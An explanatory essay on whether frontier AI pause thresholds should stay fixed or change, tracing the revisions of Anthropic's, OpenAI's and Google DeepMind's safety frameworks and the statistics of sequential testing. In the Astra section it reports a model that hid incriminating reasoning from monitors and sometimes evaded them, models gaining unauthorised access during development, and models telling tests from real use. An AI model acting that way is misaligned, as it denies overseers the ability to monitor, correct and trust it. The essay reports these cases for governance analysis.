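# Should the thresholds for pausing frontier AI be fixed or change over time?

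## What a pause threshold is and which parts of it can change

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network without human help. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model at a given level of capability. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring users, restricting access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

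A pause threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which training, internal use or release must stop until some condition is met. Company policies, some laws and many proposals include such thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It is still unsettled whether a threshold should stay where its makers first set it or change with the evidence, the time remaining and the behaviour of rival developers.

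### The conditional promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes the promise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot do this should not even keep such a model, which in practice probably means halting development at the first warning signs.

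A pause threshold is appealing partly because people who disagree about whether or when AI will reach a given capability can agree to the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the commitment to require real safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive expects it to require little more than some testing.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, gives two reasons for naming X beforehand. First, safeguards against biological and cyber threats can take a long time to build, so developers need notice. Second, without a level agreed in advance, decisions become ad hoc and outsiders have no standard to hold a company to. These are good reasons to publish a threshold early, but they don't show that it must be constant, since a developer can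 also publish in advance a level that rises or falls along a known path.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a pause threshold stated as a probability and size of harm. Aviation regulators work this way when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A capability threshold is a pause threshold stated as something the model can do. (Some rules go by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure and only loosely related to danger.)

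Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, advise companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. To set a capability threshold this way, a company decides how much risk is too much, models how a capability could lead to harm, and finds the level of capability at which the estimated risk reaches the limit.

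A risk threshold addresses what people care about more directly than a capability threshold does, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum brief attributes this to missing historical data, failure modes without precedent, and the difficulty of modelling how people and systems interact. Model evaluations have problems too, but they at least involve observing what a model does or fails to do. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, and would give the estimates a more direct role if they improved. They also think risk thresholds are useful when capability thresholds go out of date, because a company can use the stated risk limit to reset them.

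A recent attempt at that middle step shows how far it can get. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compute expected harm for each type of attack as

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the remaining harm across types of attack, and scale the total by how widely the developer releases the model. This produces numbers for cyberattacks, though the inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reached a similar conclusion after a meeting of experts. It recommended quantitative tiers that tie capabilities to expected harm, and systematic qualitative modelling where quantification fails.

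Many developers have skipped the first step, setting a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16 percent on this step because the framework stated no maximum acceptable risk apart from its capability levels. If a company that has never stated a tolerance raises its capability threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards have improved or it is accepting more risk.

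### Four parts that move separately

"The threshold moved" can describe at least four different events, because a pause threshold has four parts.

The risk tolerance is how much risk the decision maker accepts, however that risk is measured. Changing it is a judgement about values, and a company could lower it without learning anything new about its models.

The capability serves as the measure of that risk, but how much risk it indicates depends on circumstances outside the model. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. If more groups start looking for help with a pathogen, the same capability carries more risk. Test results also depend on the test conditions. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network used by Anterola and colleagues, models do better the more text they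 may generate, with no plateau so far. A threshold that doesn't specify how much text a model may generate therefore becomes stricter or looser depending on how much each tester allows.

The strength of evidence is how sure anyone must be that a model has crossed the line. In the same network test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Suppose the line is a true completion rate of 5 percent.

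- A rule that goes by the observed rate stops both models.
- A rule that demands confidence that the line *has* been crossed stops only Mythos Preview. Its 95 percent confidence interval starts at about 26 percent, while that of GPT-5.5 starts at about 3 percent.
- A rule that demands confidence that the line has *not* been crossed stops both, and would also stop a model that failed all ten attempts. Ten failures are still compatible with a completion rate of 31 percent. It would take 72 failures in a row to clear such a model.

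The capability line is identical in all three rules. Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler trigger, which fires when the lower end of the interval is above zero. They intend this to prevent a single noisy run from firing the trigger. But with the exact interval they use, the lower end rises above zero at the first success, so one lucky run is still enough.

In practice, companies have leaned towards requiring some evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a "buffer", in which the response begins when tests suggest the capability is near. Tests are usually easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably well below the threshold. That inference is weaker if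 models can tell a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. The same written standard of evidence can then allow more risk than it did before.

The response is what must happen once the evidence has been gathered. It might be further testing, new safeguards, a halt to release or a halt to training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a response that usually has two stages. Reaching an "enabling capability threshold" triggers closer assessment and stronger safeguards, and a further judgement about the remaining risk then determines whether training or release may go ahead. A company could greatly weaken its policy without changing any capability threshold by requiring only a review where it used to require a halt.

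### A worked example

Suppose a decision maker accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year. The figure is only there to make the arithmetic easy. Write T for the tolerance, R for the yearly risk a model would carry with no safeguards, and e for the share of that risk the safeguards remove. The model is acceptable when

R × (1 − e) ≤ T,

so the highest acceptable unprotected risk is T ÷ (1 − e).

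A model with 4 percent unprotected risk needs safeguards that remove three quarters of it. Now the safeguards improve and remove nine tenths. A model with 10 percent unprotected risk becomes acceptable, since a tenth of 10 percent is 1 percent. The capability line has moved a long way and the tolerance has not moved at all. Other changes can move the same line:

| What changes | Tolerance (T) | Share of risk removed (e) | Highest acceptable unprotected risk |
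|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 75% | 4% |
| Safeguards improve | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Safeguards improve, but the rule credits only what tests firmly establish | 1% | 80% | 5% |
| Tolerance doubles, safeguards stay the same | 2% | 75% | 8% |

Someone who saw only the last column could easily mistake the doubled tolerance for a technical advance.

The higher threshold also leaves less room for error. If safeguards believed to remove 90 percent of the risk actually remove 80 percent, the model with 10 percent unprotected risk has a remaining risk of 2 percent a year, twice the limit. The same ten-point error would raise the 4 percent model's risk only from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. Better safeguards do justify a higher capability threshold, but the higher it is, the more the case for it depends on measuring those safeguards accurately.

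The cyber estimates of Anterola and colleagues have the same structure, but with money in place of probability. To keep expected extra harm under a benchmark of $1 billion a year, they calculate that developers of a model able to complete network attacks would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access would create. Halving the benchmark to $500 million roughly halves the allowed exposure, to 0.74 percent. They offer these figures as targets for auditors and caution that the figures don't show that any existing safeguard is good enough.

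### Fixed, scheduled and evidence-driven thresholds

A fixed threshold keeps the same value until someone formally replaces it. A scheduled threshold follows a published timetable, such as a tolerance of 1 percent this year and half a percent from the year after next. An evidence-driven threshold changes in response to specified observations, by a rule published in advance. The formula above would be evidence-driven if a developer committed to recalculating its capability line after each independent test of its safeguards. A discretionary revision is a change that no earlier rule prescribed, as when a company reaches its line, finds its safeguards unready, and raises the line.

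One policy can combine several of these. In the worked example, the tolerance is fixed while the capability threshold is evidence-driven, so whether "the threshold" should be fixed depends on which part is meant. Any of them can also be subject to discretionary revision, since a company can abandon a schedule as easily as a constant. A change made under pressure when a model reaches the threshold raises different worries from a change produced by a published formula.

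### What experts said about setting and reviewing thresholds

The fullest evidence of expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. In September and October 2024, they asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

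Respondents strongly favoured thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) and rejected letting companies alone set them (−1.43). They leaned against governments acting alone (−0.42) and preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). These views reflected a widely shared worry that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

Respondents strongly supported "future-proof" thresholds (1.47), described in the questionnaire as thresholds that someone updates periodically according to the state of the art. Schuett and colleagues concede that the term can also mean nearly the opposite, a threshold robust enough to survive technical change, so the score is not clear support for changing thresholds. Respondents also wanted regular checks on whether systems exceed the thresholds (1.41), which is compatible with keeping the thresholds fixed.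 Another statement in the questionnaire was that risk thresholds should not change as AI systems become more capable, but its average score is not in the written results.

Agreement was weaker on pausing. Experts supported a pause when a model crosses a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place (0.83). They were less supportive when asked more generally whether capability thresholds should determine a pause in development (0.50), and their disagreement on this question was among the widest in the survey. Support for pausing was much stronger at "red lines" (1.27), meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

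Koessler and colleagues' advice to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds got modest support, with an average score of 0.54. The average was about 0.70 among respondents outside the private sector and about −0.08 among those inside it. Respondents were evenly divided on a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold. The sample was small, fewer people answered the later questions, and the format presupposed that thresholds are worth having, so the scores are best read as a record of what informed people thought in late 2024.

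### Three reasons a threshold might move

The time remaining in the dangerous period is one factor that could change the threshold. A tolerated risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 2 percent over two years and nearly 10 percent over ten. Someone who cares about the total risk might therefore want the yearly limit to depend on how long the period will last, and to revise it as the end approaches.

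Rivals also matter, because if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the pause may reduce the total danger only a little. The Frontier Model Forum report contrasts a baseline fixed at a particular date, which could handicap a careful developer, with one based on marginal risk, meaning the risk one developer adds to what others already create. The marginal baseline adjusts as the field changes, but it allows "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and together add a lot.

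The decision to pause also has to account for information still to come. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A pause can give developers time to find out whether safeguards work. But some of the relevant evidence may come only from building and studying more capable models, so it is unclear whether the prospect of learning more should make a developer stop sooner or later.

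## How AI companies' thresholds have been written, revised and applied

Developers have been deciding whether to keep or change their thresholds since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have each had a model near or past a threshold they had set earlier, and their responses are the most direct evidence of what happens to thresholds under pressure.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023, and the company keeps a public log of its versions (Anthropic, 2026). The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that reached a stated capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, needed the safeguards of a higher level. Anthropic committed to pausing training whenever its models needed safeguards that it could not yet put in place.

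When Anthropic first promised to stop until it met the required standard, it hadn't yet written that standard for the most dangerous models. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

Anthropic's board could amend its Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. The second version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without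 equivalent safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic based its first revisions on a year of trying to comply with its own policy. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy mentioned, which covered a sixfold increase in scale. Version 2.0 of the policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval matters because a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold without testing it, and models can improve a great deal in six months.

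Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic also committed to reviewing its capability thresholds each time it moved up to a new set of safeguards. This published rule set when Anthropic must review the thresholds, but not whether or how they should change.

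On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard that lists the kinds of attacker the company need not be able to keep out. The footnote had explicitly listed only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new wording listed insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which was close to a threshold, and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

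Anthropic called the amendment minor, and it may well have been. The capability threshold stayed the same, and the company did put costly new safeguards in place, including classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. Still, Anthropic made the requirement easier to meet just before it applied, and no earlier rule had prescribed the change.

Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was above the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it could not show that the model was safely below it either. Under its policy, that was enough to require stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 later that year, treating it as having reached the threshold for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause such harm. Both companies could take this precaution because the safeguards were ready.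 Anthropic has described the burden of ASL-3 on its operations as reasonable, but warned that this might not be true at higher levels.

### Version 3.0 and after

Anthropic's models next approached the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that it had found Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Because it did not want to rely on that judgement alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which included some of the analysis it would have owed if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

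Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial it had supported also produced ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic's own uncertainty about the risk left it with a weak public case for urging them to move faster. A company acting alone might also be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described the strongest security level as "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

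Anthropic noted that studies like the laboratory trial take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A rule that requires proof of danger will therefore tend to take effect too late for the model it was written for, while a rule that requires proof of safety will stop almost every new model.

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it split the policy into a list of what it plans to do whatever others do and a more ambitious list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix on competitors keeps a conditional version of the old pause. Broadly, Anthropic would delay a model that carried significant catastrophic risk if it believed it had a significant lead over its rivals. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the rewrite broke a promise.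 The trigger for stopping used to depend on the model and Anthropic's safeguards, and now also depends on the rest of the field.

Anthropic replaced its firmer commitments with two forms of disclosure. The first is a series of Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and describes gaps between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding but promises to grade itself on publicly.

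These goals have had some effect. Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards, at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026. Public goals may well speed up work on safeguards, as the original policy did. But unlike under that policy, Anthropic does not have to stop a model if it misses a goal.

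Several smaller revisions followed. In version 3.0, Anthropic had described its threshold for automated AI research as compressing two years of past AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and others took it to mean doubling the overall rate of progress. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed the second meaning and said that the substance hadn't significantly changed. Overall progress also depends on computing power and other inputs, so researchers could become twice as productive well before the rate of progress doubled. A model would therefore probably reach the threshold later under the meaning Anthropic confirmed than under the other.

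Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which leaves unclear whether the threshold became stricter or looser. Version 3.4 followed in July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Thresholds are likely to change often while people are still learning to measure these capabilities, but the changes make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model that is below the line today would have been below it in February.

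In November 2026, Anthropic postponed a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a new model, until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a different response, a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that pauses releases can still train a more capable model and use it internally, whereas postponing a training run delays the model itself.

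*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Earlier that month, the Swedish news site Techkoll (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It isn't clear whether that part required the postponement. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

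"At least January" gives outsiders the earliest date that training might resume, but not the conditions that must be met first. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and restart conditions might fit naturally there.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

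OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas of risk, taking safeguards into account. It could release a model that scored Medium or below, and could continue developing one that scored High or below.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept only the top two levels, High and Critical, and applied them to capability alone, with safeguards judged separately. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, safeguards must also do this during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI was to halt further development at Critical until it had specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

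OpenAI's High standard depends heavily on how the word "sufficiently" is interpreted. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard very vague because readers could not tell what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI has stated no risk tolerance, so it decides case by case how much risk to accept.

The people who make that decision work for OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In August 2026, there was a dispute over whether the team that does the underlying work still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI said the team remained.

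OpenAI also announced a clause about rivals in 2025. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions that the company attached:

- It would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
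- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards. An advantage of the clause is that OpenAI specified the event and the conditions before any rival had triggered it, which most revisions in this history did not do. But OpenAI alone judges whether each condition is met, and the clause doesn't limit how far the requirements may fall. Overall risk could also creep up if several developers relaxed their requirements in turn, even if each met the condition about overall risk.

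In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI says there that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, including practices that exceed what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. Both companies therefore make their strongest commitments in their voluntary documents.

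### Astra and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated it High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. The next model, Astra, raised the question of whether a model had reached the level above High.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let compliant work continue. Axios, in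 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reported that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

Other pauses in the same months had different causes. Two followed security incidents in which models under development gained access that OpenAI had not authorised. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the summer pauses, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) gives the dates of the autumn one.

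| When | What OpenAI stopped | Cause | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks between the July incident and 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Security incident | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Possible Critical capability | Each piece of work had to comply |
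| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The incident and Astra's capabilities together | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security incident | OpenAI investigated and addressed the gap |

Only one pause in the table followed directly from the capability threshold, and it was partial. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued throughout August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The widest stoppages came from incidents, which the capability levels were not designed to detect. A model can be well below Critical and still do damage if nobody is monitoring it.

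On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in browser software. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking this test. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, but at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

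This is close to what the advocates of if-then commitments had hoped for. OpenAI had published the threshold more than a year earlier. It acted when it could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, before it was certain, and it strengthened safeguards before release. It never invoked the clause about rivals. But OpenAI wrote many of the detailed security requirements in the same weeks that it was deciding what work could continue, and then judged for itself that it had met them. It had also restarted the large training run, meant for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that the current version was Critical.

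A safeguard can look much stronger against a casual user than against a persistent one. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent, so the share getting through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, a factor of almost five. If harm were proportional to that share, Astra's risk without safeguards could be nearly five times Sol's, and the risk remaining with safeguards would be the same. But attackers can try again. If every attempt against a given model had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time against Astra and more than 99 percent of the time against Sol, an improvement of less than a factor of two. OpenAI also uses classifiers, account monitoring and limits on access, so neither figure is an estimate of the real danger.

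OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better aligned than Sol, in the sense that it respected restrictions more reliably, but was harder to monitor. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra had more control over that reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Capability increased and one of the safeguards became less dependable in the same model, so unprotected risk and the effect of safeguards can't be treated as separate quantities. A developer that raises its capability threshold because its safeguards have improved needs to retest those safeguards on each new model.

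On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its framework to bring together safeguards across training and release. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

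The new framework does not appear to be out. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses models against the High and Critical levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the larger of the two GPT-6.2 models reached High for AI self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 had reached neither level in July.

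OpenAI's practice has become stricter than its published framework. It now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employees and from employees to the public. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing used to run models in the cases it covered. Until OpenAI writes the new requirements into a threshold, outsiders have little to hold the company to if it later relaxes them.

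### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets capability thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels, and uses early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. If adequate safeguards aren't available, the company's response may include pausing release or further development. Because of the word "may", this promise is weaker than the one Anthropic made in 2023 and also harder to break.

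The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each threshold, set out a procedure for deciding on safeguards before release, and addressed models that might deliberately undermine human control. It also said that Google DeepMind's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not list conditions that must be met before it could use this clause. The third version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended safety reviews beyond public releases to large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research.

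Google DeepMind has also acted on warnings before establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and it released the model with additional safeguards.

Other companies follow the same pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares their policies. The shared elements include commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before safeguards are ready, and intentions to update the policy periodically under a stated procedure. METR stresses that each policy takes its own approach. Meta's framework of February 2025, for instance, provided for stopping development at its highest risk level and withholding release at the level below. It counted a model as crossing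 the threshold only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Once another developer's model offers the same help, Meta's model no longer crosses the threshold, even if Meta has not revised its framework.

### Which part moved

The stated procedures mostly cover who approves a change and how the company announces it. They rarely determine what the new threshold will be, so nearly every revision below was discretionary, including those that made a policy stricter.

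Companies changed their capability thresholds less than the responses those thresholds trigger. The two clearest cases of loosening, both at Anthropic, came within about two weeks of a public decision about a model at or near a threshold. OpenAI mostly became stricter after something had gone wrong. These are only a few cases from a few companies, and each company had reasons that would have been worth considering at a quieter time. Still, the timing is a reason to check first whether the required responses have changed when a developer says that its thresholds have not.

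| Change | Part that moved | Direction | Did an earlier rule prescribe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: evaluations every six months instead of three | Strength of evidence | Looser | No |
| Anthropic, March 2025: new weapons threshold, research threshold split in two | Capability | More detailed | No |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025: more insiders excluded from the security standard | Response | Looser | No |
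| Anthropic, 22 May 2025: ASL-3 safeguards activated | None; the company applied its rule | Unchanged | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026: unilateral pause dropped | Response | Looser | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026: research threshold clarified | Capability | Excludes the stricter reading | No |
| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons threshold revised | Capability | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic, November 2026: pretraining run postponed | Response | Stricter | Unclear |
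| OpenAI, April 2025: clause on rivals | Response | Looser if used | No, but it sets conditions for later changes |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026: non-compliant Astra work paused | None; the company applied its rule | Unchanged | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026: more monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment during training | Strength of evidence and response | Stricter | Only in part, through the duty to have safeguards at Critical |
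| OpenAI, September 2026: Astra released with stronger safeguards | None; OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient | Unchanged on paper | Yes, though the rule left "sufficient" to OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: reviews extended to large internal deployments | Response | Stricter | No |

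## Sequential tests and when a constant stopping line is best

In each of these cases, someone had to decide when test results were strong enough to act on. Statisticians have studied this decision since the 1940s as sequential testing, in which a tester decides after each result whether to stop. A stopping boundary is the value of a running statistic at which the test stops. For several standard problems, the best boundary is provably constant under stated conditions. These results concern how strong the evidence for a pause must be, not how much capability or risk is acceptable, which a pause threshold must also settle.

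### Wald's test

During the Second World War, a US naval officer complained that ordnance trials continued long after an experienced observer could see which design was better. In response, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which he set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

Suppose a tester gives a model randomly chosen tasks and counts serious failures, such as deleting a user's files without permission. The test compares two hypotheses, that the model fails in 2 percent of runs and that it fails in 10 percent. The tester accepts a 5 percent chance of stopping a model whose true rate is 2 percent (α = 0.05) and a 10 percent chance of clearing one whose true rate is 10 percent (β = 0.10).

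After each run, the tester divides the probability of the result under the 10 percent hypothesis by its probability under the 2 percent hypothesis, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total, the log-likelihood ratio:

- A failure adds ln(0.10 ÷ 0.02) = 1.61.
- A clean run adds ln(0.90 ÷ 0.98) = −0.085.

Testing continues while the total lies between two lines:

- upper line: ln((1 − β) ÷ α) = ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 2.89
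- lower line: ln(β ÷ (1 − α)) = ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25

At the upper line the tester stops the model, and at the lower line the tester clears it.

| Runs so far | Failures | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.96 | Stop the model |
| 6 | 2 | 2.88 | Keep testing |
| 27 | 0 | −2.30 | Clear the model |
| 27 | 1 | −0.60 | Keep testing |
| 47 | 1 | −2.31 | Clear the model |

Two failures within the first five runs are enough to stop the model, and 27 clean runs in a row clear it. One failure cancels out about 19 clean runs.

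Wald's formulas for the lines are approximate because the total can jump past a line instead of landing on it. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves upper limits on the resulting error rates. Here, the tester wrongly stops at most 5.6 percent of the safer models and wrongly clears at most 10.5 percent of the more dangerous ones. The actual rates are about 3 percent and just under 10 percent.

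The test takes about 42 runs on average if the true rate is 2 percent and about 35 if it is 10 percent. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 65 to meet the same two error limits.

### Why the lines are constant

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is correct. The MIT notes call the result unexpectedly strong, since one might have expected that a tester could save observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other.

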